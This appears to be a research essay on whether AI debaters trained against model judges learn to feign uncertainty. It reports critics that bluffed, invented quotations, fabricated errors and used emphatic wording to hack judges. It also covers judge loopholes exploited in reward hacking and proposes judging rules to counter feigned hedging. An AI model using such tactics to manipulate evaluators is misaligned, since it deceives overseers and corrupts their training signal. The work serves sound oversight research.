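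The critic probably could have told the judge more than it did. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They then rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which gave it a reason to confirm correct solutions, but it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change. They did not study the critic's wording in these runs, so it is unclear whether the critic went back to conceding.

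Allowing draws is another way to let debaters be candid. In preliminary runs with draws, debate performed about as well as the baseline without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues mention these runs only briefly, and it's hard to tell whether the draws caused this result.

None of this directly predicts what would happen to hedges. A critic that confirms a solution concedes the whole dispute, while a debater that hedges one claim concedes only a little and may gain trust for its other claims. In the main version of this game, the critic had one short turn and was told to make one decisive point, so it had few other claims that could benefit from that trust. In a longer debate with many separate claims, small admissions would have more chance to help the debater.

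### Capital letters and invented quotations

Kenton and colleagues report that their critic used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They got good results only when they limited the length of its critiques. Without a limit, the critiques grew until the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic was more aggressive and emphatic under the loosest limit, 150 words, than under tighter ones. They think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

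Emphasis may not have won these debates. The researchers attribute the critic's dominance to the judge's preference for long text, and the model judges in the EMBER tests did not reward boosters such as "certainly". Capital letters could affect judges differently from boosters, or they could be a harmless habit that training never removed. To find out, researchers would need to rewrite the critiques in a calmer tone and have the judge vote again.

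The critic bluffed more when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solver's work or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could write a rebuttal, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations.

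The rebuttal still made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether training is working, since a debate can sound more forceful and less honest while providing a better training signal.

The critic also bluffed without claiming an error. In one transcript with the weaker judge, the solver had solved the problem correctly, and the critic only asked the judge to take particular care in examining the solver's calculation of a derivative, which was correct, and the conclusions drawn from it. This works much like a hedge about someone else's claim, because it raises a doubt without committing the critic to anything the solver could refute. The solver replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge sided with the solver. One of the critic's prompts includes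 advice to do almost exactly this when the critic can't find a mistake, so the critic may not have learned the tactic from the reward.

Prompts had much less influence when they conflicted with the reward. The researchers told some solvers to give convincing wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the solvers went back to solving the problems correctly. Some critics, told to mislead the judge, kept fabricating errors when paired with the weaker judge because it kept accepting them. An instruction to be open about uncertainty would probably work no better than the Honest Broker prompt if following it lost a debater votes.

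These descriptions of style come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts. Apart from the solver's impersonations, most are given without rates, so "rarely concedes" could mean 1% of the time or 10%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand which behaviors debate prevents.

A concurrent experiment by another team suggests that the pattern is not limited to Gemini models. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic in that experiment also learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques while the solver became more accurate. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the critic condemned them in harsh, emotive language.

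In the longer version of that game, the critic spoke twice. It learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and reject it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. Agreeing first may have left the solver with nothing to rebut. It may also have made the critic seem fair-minded, though the experiment did not test that. The critic's agreement was part of a winning strategy rather than an assessment of the solution. Of the behaviors in these experiments, this is the closest to feigned hedging, and it developed even though the critic was not rewarded for sounding modest.

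### Does the critic's tone matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that it mostly does not. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the pressure makes the solver more accurate.

This has two problems. First, a critic that wins by bluffing also lowers the rewards of correct solutions, so the researchers had to limit how much it could write, which may keep it from explaining subtle mistakes. Second, the solver and the critic are the same model, so training it to bluff in one role could affect how it writes in the other. The solver's first responses showed no obvious sign of this, but the researchers did not test the trained model outside the debate game, where such a habit would matter most.

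Developers could avoid the problem by leaving the critic untrained, if an ordinary prompted critic is good enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using a substitute for training that needs less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then worked out what would happen if each side used the judge's scores to pick the best of several attempts. Adding a critic often made the solver more accurate, but picking the critiques that did best with the judge added almost no further accuracy.

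In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Both results could be right, because picking from a model's existing responses optimizes much less strongly than a long training run, which gives a solver time to discover what a fixed critic always misses. The Arcadia researchers raise a similar possibility.

They also describe a drawback of thinking aloud. To save money, they turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, they write, the judge "will be very suspicious". They did not measure this, but it runs against the hope that a debater will gain trust by admitting its mistakes, since the critic's admissions drew attention to how often it had been wrong.

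How much tone matters also depends on what the judge does with a critique. Elasky and colleagues used prompted critics that could agree or disagree with the solver. When these critics erred, they usually endorsed a wrong answer and seldom invented an objection. Trained critics did the opposite. This fits the idea that the reward made them hostile, although the models and tasks also differed.

In that study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The table shows how often judges did some checking themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the version without a critic, the solver alone defended its answer.

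| Debater and judge | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

In the last two pairings, the judges tended to repeat the critic's stance, so a confident or modest tone could easily have influenced them, but Elasky and colleagues did not vary the critic's tone. In the two pairings where judges checked less, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. With only five pairings, the study cannot separate the effects of these two factors.

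### How sure debaters are in private

A debater may sound sure because confident speeches win or because the model really is confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured the models' actual confidence. Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated six policy motions in three rounds. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Exactly one side wins, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100% and average 50%.

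| Opponent and information | Average after first speech | Average after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A copy, with both debaters seeing each other's numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Debaters became more confident after reading the other side's arguments, even when they faced a copy of themselves and knew the odds were even. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chances of winning above 75%. AI judges favored the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so 50% was not the right estimate for every debater, but that cannot explain why both sides expected to win.

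None of the models in this study had trained on debate verdicts, so debate training did not cause their overconfidence. Preference training, which tends to raise stated confidence, may have contributed. Prompting the models to consider how their opponent might win removed some of the overconfidence, reducing the rise in their confidence over the debate from 10 or 11 points to about 3.

These numbers don't measure how sure the speeches sounded. A debater could put its chances at 90% and still write cautiously, or expect to lose and write "undoubtedly" throughout. It could also expect to win with an argument it considers weak, so its estimated chance of winning is different from its belief in a claim. If a debater's wording did follow its private confidence, the debater would hedge least in its last speech, just before the judge decides.

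Even the private numbers do not directly show what a model believes. When a model debated a copy of itself and its private reasoning mentioned a specific chance of winning, the number it then stated did not match in 17.6% of cases. The rate was 20.4% when the opponent could see the stated number. In some of these cases, the model openly described a betting strategy in its reasoning. The two rates are close and average confidence was almost the same in both conditions, so there is little sign that models bluffed more when their opponent could see the number. The judge never saw these numbers, and debaters might bluff more if it could.

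### Changing the style on purpose

Training transcripts can show which wording became common but not whether it changed any verdicts. To test that, researchers have to alter the style and keep the case the same. Liu and colleagues came closest in their study of detective stories. The 8.6-point shift towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) combines all four manipulations: length, jargon, fallacies and an early anchor. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant. Each is based on a fraction of the 369 judges, so the study supports a general effect of rhetorical manipulation without showing which kinds work.

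Speaking order seems to have mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The study had only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves may explain some of the difference.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it less often than the other judges did (48% versus 63%). Judges gave their verdict before saying which side was biased, so some may have called a side biased because they already disbelieved it. Still, a debater whose hedging looked like a tactic might also lose votes. Only about 30% of judges identified the manipulated side, though, and an insincere "I may be wrong about this" is probably harder to spot than a page of legal jargon.

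Liu and colleagues did not include hedging among their four manipulations. They also instructed their models to use each style, so they did not test whether training would produce those styles. The other experiments in this section did not vary or reward hedging either. The runs with draws and the critic rewarded for true verdicts came closest, but they concerned conceding a dispute rather than expressing partial doubt.

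Much of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could take finished debates, add hedges to one side's minor claims, and see whether the verdicts change. To study training, they could count the hedges in speeches from successive versions of a debater and compare the counts with how consistently each version gives the same answer. They would also need a count from before debate training, because the starting model may already hedge very little.

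## Whether debaters would learn to feign uncertainty

Nobody has trained debaters against a judge who gives credit for hedging, so a prediction about what they would learn has to combine a simple model of their incentives with evidence from other kinds of reward hacking. Debaters would learn to feign uncertainty only if it won more votes than it lost and if they tried it during training.

### Free signals are easy to copy

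Economists call a free, non-binding message "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends such a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver can learn a lot from the message if the two want similar things, but learns nothing if their interests are too far apart.

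A debater on the wrong side wants the judge to decide wrongly. The phrase "I may be wrong about this" is informative to the judge only if honest and dishonest debaters use it at different rates, and nothing about the phrase itself prevents dishonest debaters from using it as often as honest ones do.

Other signals are harder to fake because they are harder to send for someone who lacks the quality they indicate. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can indicate ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people. Quoting a passage that the judge can look up is this kind of signal, because an honest debater can usually find a suitable passage and a dishonest one may have none to quote.

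Suppose one debater is honest, the other is dishonest, and the judge starts with no idea which is which. The judge believes honest debaters hedge in 60% of debates and dishonest ones in 20%, and at first this is accurate. After each debate, each debater's reward is the probability the judge assigns to that debater being the honest one.

| Who hedges | Share of debates | Honest side's reward | Dishonest side's reward |
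|---|---|---|---|
| Only the honest side | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Only the dishonest side | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When only one side hedges, the odds are 48 to 8, or six to one, that the hedger is honest, which is where the 6/7 comes from. The dishonest side's average reward is

0.48 × 1/7 + 0.08 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

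Now suppose the dishonest side starts hedging in every debate. It gets 1/2 when the honest side also hedges and 6/7 when it doesn't, so its average rises to

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 6/7 ≈ 0.64.

The honest side drops from 0.64 to 0.36, although it has done nothing differently. It can recover by hedging in every debate too. The judge then gives each side 1/2 every time and learns nothing from their hedges. Neither side can go back to speaking plainly, because the judge still believes the old rates and would give a debater that dropped its hedge only 1/7.

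A judge who noticed the change could stop giving credit for hedges. But Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed throughout training, and a fixed judge would keep trusting hedges. Human judges could revise their beliefs, but they would have to find out which debaters had been honest, and debate is meant for questions where they mostly can't. Even a judge who always knew how often honest and dishonest debaters hedged could not make hedging a sign of honesty again. Whenever some wording makes a debater look more honest, the dishonest side gains by copying it, so the rates can settle only when both sides use it equally often.

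The example also assumes that honest debaters hedge more to begin with, which is doubtful. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged more often when they were wrong. Wrong answers are not necessarily dishonest, but a judge who knew about this pattern might trust the side that did not hedge. Dishonest debaters would then have a reason to avoid hedging rather than fake it.

### How much a hedge has to cost

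Hedges are not entirely free, because they make the judge believe the hedged claim less. Suppose each hedge takes an amount *c* from the hedger's reward and gives it to the opponent. In the example, hedging raises a debater's reward from 1/2 to 6/7 if the opponent doesn't hedge, and from 1/7 to 1/2 if the opponent does. The gain is 5/14 in both cases, so feigning pays whenever

c < 5/14 ≈ 0.36.

The dishonest side gains a net 0.26 from each feigned hedge if the penalty for hedging is 0.10, but it loses 0.04 and should stop feigning if the penalty is 0.40.

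The break-even cost depends on how strongly the judge associates hedging with honesty. If the judge believed the rates were 50% and 30%, a lone hedger would get 0.70 and the break-even cost would be 0.20. With rates of 45% and 35%, it would be about 0.10. If the judge gives hedges less credit, feigning becomes less attractive, but the judge also learns less from sincere hedges.

Raising the penalty for hedging equally on both sides does not solve the problem, because the honest side would stop hedging at the same point as the dishonest side. A hedge stays informative only if the dishonest side's penalty is larger. Suppose the penalty is 0.10 for the honest side and 0.55 for the dishonest side. After the penalty, the honest side gains 0.26 by hedging and the dishonest side loses 0.19. This would hold even if the judge came to treat a hedge as proof of honesty, since the dishonest side could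 then gain at most 0.50 from hedging, which is less than its penalty.

Expressing uncertainty about a claim may hurt an honest debater's case less than a dishonest one's, because the honest debater may have other true evidence to fall back on, but it is unclear whether this happens in real debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives the idea some indirect support. In debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, though arguments against those beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings in pairwise comparisons. The paper also cites a finding that deception takes less effort with practice, so any advantage for the honest side might shrink during training.

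Hedging may also hurt the dishonest side less than the honest side. The dishonest side can save its hedges for claims that matter little to its case. It also makes more false claims, and hedging those would make a refutation less damaging.

In some debates, honest and feigned doubt even use the same words and carry the same disadvantage. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number the debaters cannot factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that the number fails a reliable primality test. The dishonest debater replies that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X.

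The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't reliably tell which one to challenge unless it can factor the number. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere and that it isn't sure where. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge might see that the two arguments are very different in kind. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions in their debates between people. In such a debate, the honest side has to admit uncertainty and the dishonest side loses nothing by copying the admission, so giving credit for admitting uncertainty would not help the judge tell the two sides apart.

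### Whether training would find the tactic

Training can reinforce only what a model produces, and models don't exploit every flaw in their judges. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether they could predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another model judging its answers. Some of their judges accepted absurd answers as correct, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare assertion that the answer is right.

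The researchers studied 14 patterns like these and calculated an "exposure" for each one before training:

exposure = N × p × f.

Here *N* is the number of responses in each training step (256), *p* is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and *f* is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If the model produces a pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the model gets about six undeserved rewards per step.

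In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often was exploited first in only 2.

The team then ran six tests in which exposure predicted one pattern and one of its two components predicted another. Exposure's prediction was correct in all six. In one of these setups, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61%, but the model exploited the second pattern first because it produced that pattern several times as often. Exploitation usually took hold after a few hundred undeserved rewards, so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time this took.

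Current models already hedge fairly often in their answers, so debaters would not need added examples of hedging to start exploiting it. By contrast, the model that Lyu and colleagues used produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses before any fine-tuning. In control runs without added examples of the patterns, it exploited none of them within 300 steps.

The other component, *f*, has no exact counterpart, because a hedged speech may deserve to win. What matters in training is whether hedged speeches win more often than the debater's other speeches on the same question. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that makes this comparison:

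p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where *q* is the share of all the starting model's responses that the judge accepts. A pattern that the judge accepts less often than average gets a negative score, however common it is. In one run, the pattern with the highest exposure never caught on, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time and accepted 26% of the model's responses overall. For a hedge, everything therefore depends on whether the judge's net reaction is positive.

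A small positive reaction from the judge would probably be enough for debaters to learn to feign uncertainty. Suppose a debater hedges a minor claim in 15% of the 256 speeches in each training step, or about 38 speeches, and the hedge raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. That gives about two extra wins per step, which is less than the random variation of about three. Over 300 steps, it gives nearly 600 extra wins, while the random variation is only about 50. The effect would be hard to see in a single batch but would steadily push training toward hedging.

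The first hedges that training reinforced might well be sincere, since a model may already hedge some claims because it doubts them. But training rewards a winning hedge whether it is sincere or feigned. If a phrase helps the debater win wherever it appears, training makes the debater more likely to use it on other questions too, including ones where it has no doubt. Similarly, when researchers rewarded models for abstaining, the models came to say "I don't know" even to questions they could answer.

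In the main runs, the model exploited flaws only on hard problems. The training algorithm sampled eight answers to each problem and scored each answer relative to the other seven. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer gets a training weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. If debate training used the same algorithm, a winning hedge would count most in debates that the debater usually loses, which would often be those where it is defending the wrong answer. This suggests that debaters might learn the tactic mainly from debates they should have lost, but no one has tested the prediction.

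The comparison is limited, most importantly because the researchers had planted the patterns. These made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs that included them, but only 3% to 3.8% in the six later tests. The patterns were also mostly short, empty responses that a program could detect, while the effect of a hedge depends on which claim it weakens and what the opponent does with it. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and faced no opponent.

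Exposure also predicts only the first flaw that a model exploits. In six of the runs, the model later adopted a second pattern that the judge accepted more often, and in at least three of these the second pattern had replaced the first by the end. Debaters might similarly start with stock phrases such as "I may be wrong" and later favor rarer admissions that judges find more convincing.

Debaters might also never learn to hedge if they learn another trick instead, such as giving long speeches or inventing quotations. Nine patterns in the main runs had enough exposure to catch on but didn't, because another pattern in the same run had higher exposure. Kenton and colleagues expect some kind of judge hacking by default, but it need not be hedging.

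### What feigned hedging could look like

Suppose one debater argues that an earthquake cracked a dam, and the other argues that weak concrete did. The concrete was the cause, and the debater arguing for the earthquake has no real doubt about any of the facts in the file.

A debater could express doubt about a side issue while sounding certain about the decisive point: "The tremor may have lasted eight seconds or ten, but it certainly opened the crack." Hedging about the breaker in the warehouse fire example is the same tactic. In the two-agent trivia game, a similar contrast made people rely only slightly more on the less hesitant answers, and the agent hedged whole answers, not details.

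Small concessions work in a similar way. The debater might write, "My opponent is right that the 1998 inspection was late." If that is true, the opponent has nothing to attack. The debater could make three such concessions to seem fair before denying the one point that matters. There is some evidence that training can produce a version of this. In one of the debate-training experiments, a critic learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and reject it in its last.

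A general disclaimer such as "I may be wrong about some of this" isn't attached to any specific claim, so it gives the judge no particular reason to believe any one claim less. It also fits any speech, so a model could easily produce it out of habit. A judge could learn to ignore the phrase, but the debater might then replace it with another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the first pattern that the model had exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the model exploited a different pattern.

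The debater could also cast doubt only on the opponent's claims, such as by asking whether anyone can be sure that the concrete samples were typical. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiments likewise cast doubt only on the books they were not promoting. In the model above, *c* is negative here, because doubt about the opponent's evidence helps the debater even if the judge gives no credit for modesty. Any credit the judge does give is an additional benefit.

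Vagueness also helps a debater even if the judge doesn't reward it. "Seismic activity played a role in the crack" could mean that the tremor caused the crack or only widened it. If the opponent shows that the crack was there before the earthquake, the debater can claim to have meant that the tremor widened it. The debater hedges to escape refutation rather than to win trust, but a judge who rewarded cautious wording would still reward the hedge. Dishonest debaters used ambiguity this way in the OpenAI debates.

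Developers have also tried to avoid rewarding vagueness in other kinds of training. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives an image description a neutral score if the judge finds no differences to check between it and the reference description. A full score could have favored descriptions that committed to very little.

Evidence from trained debaters suggests that vagueness is not always the best tactic. When Kenton and colleagues told a critic to mislead the weaker judge, it was vague and pedantic at first but later began fabricating errors, perhaps because false but precise accusations won more votes.

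Finally, a debater could mislead the judge using only sincere hedges. Barnes and Christiano describe arguments in which every claim is correct but the overall implication is false. Similarly, a debater could admit its real doubts about minor points and leave out its doubts about the main one. Researchers who only compared each hedge with the model's own uncertainty would miss this. They would also have to check the claims that the debater did not hedge.

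No one has measured how often trained debaters do any of these things, and the only evidence is a few descriptions of transcripts. If judges began to reward hedging, general disclaimers would probably appear first, because they are the easiest to produce. Small concessions and doubts about side issues would probably last longer, because judges would find them harder to dismiss.

### Why debaters might not learn it

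Debaters might avoid feigning doubt because an opponent can quote a hedge as an admission: "Even my opponent isn't sure that the tremor opened the crack." If this wins votes, opponents should learn to do it, and debaters should stop hedging their decisive claims. But it would do little to discourage feigned doubt about irrelevant details, such as how long the tremor lasted. Quoting such a hedge would use up words, and the critics in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments had at most 150. No study has measured how much quoting a hedge changes verdicts.

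Debaters with an assigned side often can't express doubt about their main answer. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they could not "concede or abandon" their assigned statement and that winning was the primary objective. A rule like this mostly rules out sincere doubt about the answer. That doubt would be the most useful to a judge, who mainly wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The debater can still make small concessions and express doubt about details or the opponent's evidence, and this doubt can be feigned.

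Another objection is that debaters have little reason to concede anything in a zero-sum game. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that a dishonest debater in such a game does best by contesting all of its opponent's arguments, even if this gives it only a slim chance of winning. This fits the behavior of Kenton and colleagues' critic, whose concessions almost disappeared during training. The objection is a good reason to expect few concessions on points that could decide the debate, but it doesn't apply to a concession about a late inspection, which gives up no chance of winning.

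The best-supported objection is that current judges penalize hedges. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did so, as did the model judges in the EMBER comparisons. These measurements combine any trust gained by hedging with any loss of belief in the hedged claim, and the net effect is negative. Debaters trained with such judges would learn to use fewer hedges, both sincere and feigned.

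But none of those tests looked at a hedge on a minor point in a long speech, where the total might even be positive.

The proposal to give credit for doubt is also meant to change how judges react. If new instructions made the credit for hedging larger than the existing penalty, the penalty would no longer discourage debaters from feigning doubt. Developers would find it hard to set the right credit because the penalty varies from claim to claim. Suppose the penalty for a hedge is 0.20 on a debater's main answer and 0.02 on a minor detail. A judge would have to give a credit of 0.20 to offset the penalty for honest doubt about the main answer. The same credit would give the debater a net gain of 0.18 for expressing doubt about the detail, whether or not it had any.

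A difference in tone might influence the judge more in a debate where both sides propose an answer than in a debate over a single solution. In a side experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The judge makes a similar comparison when both debaters propose an answer.

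Barnes and Christiano also argue that stating an honest probability is a poor way to win a debate. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever number is closer to the truth once it is known, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time.

The same thing happens at lower probabilities. If a debater honestly answers 60%, an opponent who says 100% wins 60% of the time. Understating confidence is much worse, since a debater who says 90% when the honest answer is 98% wins only 2% of the time. When the judge will find out whether a claim is true, this kind of scoring encourages false certainty and strongly discourages feigned doubt.

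This is arithmetic, not an experiment, and it applies only if the judge eventually learns whether the claim is true. In a real debate many claims stay unsettled, and the judge has to rely partly on which debater seems more trustworthy. Debaters might therefore learn to sound certain about claims that the judge can check and doubtful about minor claims that nobody will check. When the judge checked their confident claims, most would be true. The judge might conclude that these debaters know when to be unsure, even if their hedges had nothing to do with their actual doubts.

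## Judging rules that make feigned uncertainty costly

One way to counter feigned doubt is to remove hedges from the transcript, so that no hedge can help a debater. The other judging rules try to make insincere hedges hurt a debater more than sincere ones, and they differ mainly in how they test whether a doubt is sincere. Nobody has tried any of these rules on debaters that had learned to feign doubt, so the evidence comes from theory and from related problems.

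### Removing hedges and boosters

The simplest rule is to strip words such as "probably" and "certainly" from both sides' speeches before the judge reads them. In the EMBER tests, judges lost accuracy mainly when one response hedged and the other didn't, and this rule would remove that difference.

Telling judges to ignore style may not be enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Better prompts, along with showing each pair in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on a general benchmark by 11.5 percentage points. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not significant. Soumik did not test hedges.

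A filter that works from a word list would sometimes delete words that don't express the debater's own doubt, and it would miss some that do. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes "could", "may" and "appear", which is fine for counting hedges. But deleting "could" from "the inspector could see the fuse box" removes a fact about the inspector, not a doubt. Matching words against the list also picks up those inside quotations, which were rare in that study's material. Debaters often quote evidence, and deleting "probably" from an inspector's report would falsify it. The filter would also miss hedges such as "I can't be sure from the log".

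A language model could edit more sensibly, but even perfect editing would remove sincere doubt. A claim that the debater thought 60% likely would reach the judge as a flat assertion, and the judge might take it for a lie if the opponent refuted it. Debaters could still seem modest by making small concessions, which need no hedging words.

A gentler version rewrites hedges instead of deleting them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how confident an answer sounds to readers, then uses answers of known correctness to learn how often answers that sound that confident are right. Another model rewrites the answer with hedges that match that frequency. Across five open-weight models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%. If a debater's hedges were unrelated to its mistakes, the correction would give all its claims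 nearly the same confidence, and they would end up with similar hedges. But developers would need claims with known answers, and would have to relearn the correction whenever the debater's hedging changed.

### Scoring a sample of claims

Developers could instead require a probability for each claim, check a random sample of claims after the debate, and score those with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Under the Brier score, a debater that believes a claim has probability *p* but states *q* adds (p − q)² to its expected loss. If developers check a share *k* of claims and multiply the losses by a weight *W*, misstating a probability costs

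W × k × (p − q)².

Suppose a debater is 90% sure of a claim but says 60% because the judge trusts modest debaters more, which will raise its reward by 0.05. If developers check 10% of claims and leave the weight at 1, the feigned doubt lowers the debater's expected reward by only 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, so it still gains overall. With a weight of 10, the expected loss is 0.09, and the debater does better to report 90%.

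Smaller lies still benefit the debater, because the penalty grows with the square of the misstatement. If the judge gives credit in proportion to the understatement, at 0.05 for every 30 points, understating by δ gains δ/6 and loses δ². The debater does best at δ = 1/12, which means saying about 82% instead of 90%. Each doubling of the penalty's weight halves the understatement but never eliminates it. A proper scoring rule stops being proper once the judge also rewards low numbers. The judge could add the missing eight points back, but only if the credit for modesty were the same for every claim.

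High weights also make training noisier. With a weight of 10, a debater that states 90% confidence in a false claim loses 8.1 points if developers happen to check it, while winning the debate is worth 1 point.

At least some checks should be random, even though it might seem more efficient to check only the claims on which the debaters disagree. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people report on one another, describes checking only disputed claims in poverty programs and notes that the mere possibility of an audit can discourage misreporting. In debate, though, this approach would miss the feigned doubts that are likely to last longest, because an opponent has little reason to dispute how many seconds a tremor lasted. The checks should also include claims that take a lot of work to settle, or debaters could learn to be honest only about claims that are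 easy to check.

If developers can't check any claims, *k* is zero and misstating a probability carries no penalty. Scoring the probabilities against the judge's verdict would not solve this, because the debater would then score best by reporting how likely the judge is to accept the claim. A debater with a convincing argument for a false claim would report a high probability, such as 95%.

Rewarding debaters for agreeing with each other is no substitute for checking either. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares spot checks alone with schemes that also score people's reports against other people's. Under the conditions it studies, the combined schemes need at least as much checking as spot checks alone. Two debaters are often copies of one model and share its mistakes, so their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

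Claim-level scoring also misses doubts that debaters can't express as a probability, such as whether a word in the question is ambiguous. And debaters could pad their speeches with obvious truths stated with 99% confidence to improve their average score.

### Comparing stated and internal confidence

When developers have no answer key, they can compare a debater's stated confidence with its answers under repeated sampling. They ask the debater a neutral question about the disputed claim, perhaps 20 times, and count how often the answers agree with what it said in the debate. Suppose it told the judge that weak concrete was only a "possible" cause of a crack, but it blames the concrete in 19 of 20 fresh answers. If "possible" means about 50%, the hedge understates its confidence by about 45 points, and developers can reduce its reward.

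Work on faithful hedging suggests that the measurement is practical. Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings of how certain 100 answers sounded with their own labels and found a rank correlation of 0.92. GPT-5 was also right 92% of the time about whether two answers contradicted each other. Sampling adds further error. If the true agreement rate is 60%, an estimate of it from 20 samples will typically be off by about 11 points, so only large mismatches are worth penalizing.

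The neutral question matters because a debater with an assigned side may defend that side in every sample, even if it would otherwise answer differently. But training could affect the neutral answers too. If the penalty depends on the gap between how much a debater hedges and how much its sampled answers vary, the debater can close the gap by hedging less or by answering less consistently. Developers could sample from a copy saved before debate training, which had no incentive to vary its answers, but that copy's knowledge would gradually go out of date.

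This rule also penalizes some honest doubts. A debater may give the same answer every time and still have a good reason for caution, such as knowing that questions of this type often contain a trap. Its sampled answers would suggest complete confidence, so its warning would look feigned.

### Cross-examination

An opponent can also test a hedge by asking what it depends on. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination in the 2019 OpenAI debates because dishonest debaters kept changing what they said they had meant. Under their rules, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from the point in the debate when the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know what happened afterward, so it can't adapt its answers to the attack that followed. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

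One debate was about whether a tub of water overflows when air escapes from an iceberg floating in it. The dishonest debater argued that the tub overflows because the iceberg sits deeper and displaces more water once the air is gone. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't show the water rises. If it includes the air, the total displacement doesn't change. The honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater which meaning it intended, then attack the step that fails under that meaning. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

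The same method would work on some feigned hedges. In the dam example, the opponent could ask, "Would your conclusion change if the tremor lasted eight seconds instead of ten?" If the answer is no, the judge learns that the admission did not weaken the debater's case. A debater that wrote "I may be wrong about some of this" would have to name a claim, which the opponent could attack, or decline to name one, which would make the disclaimer look empty.

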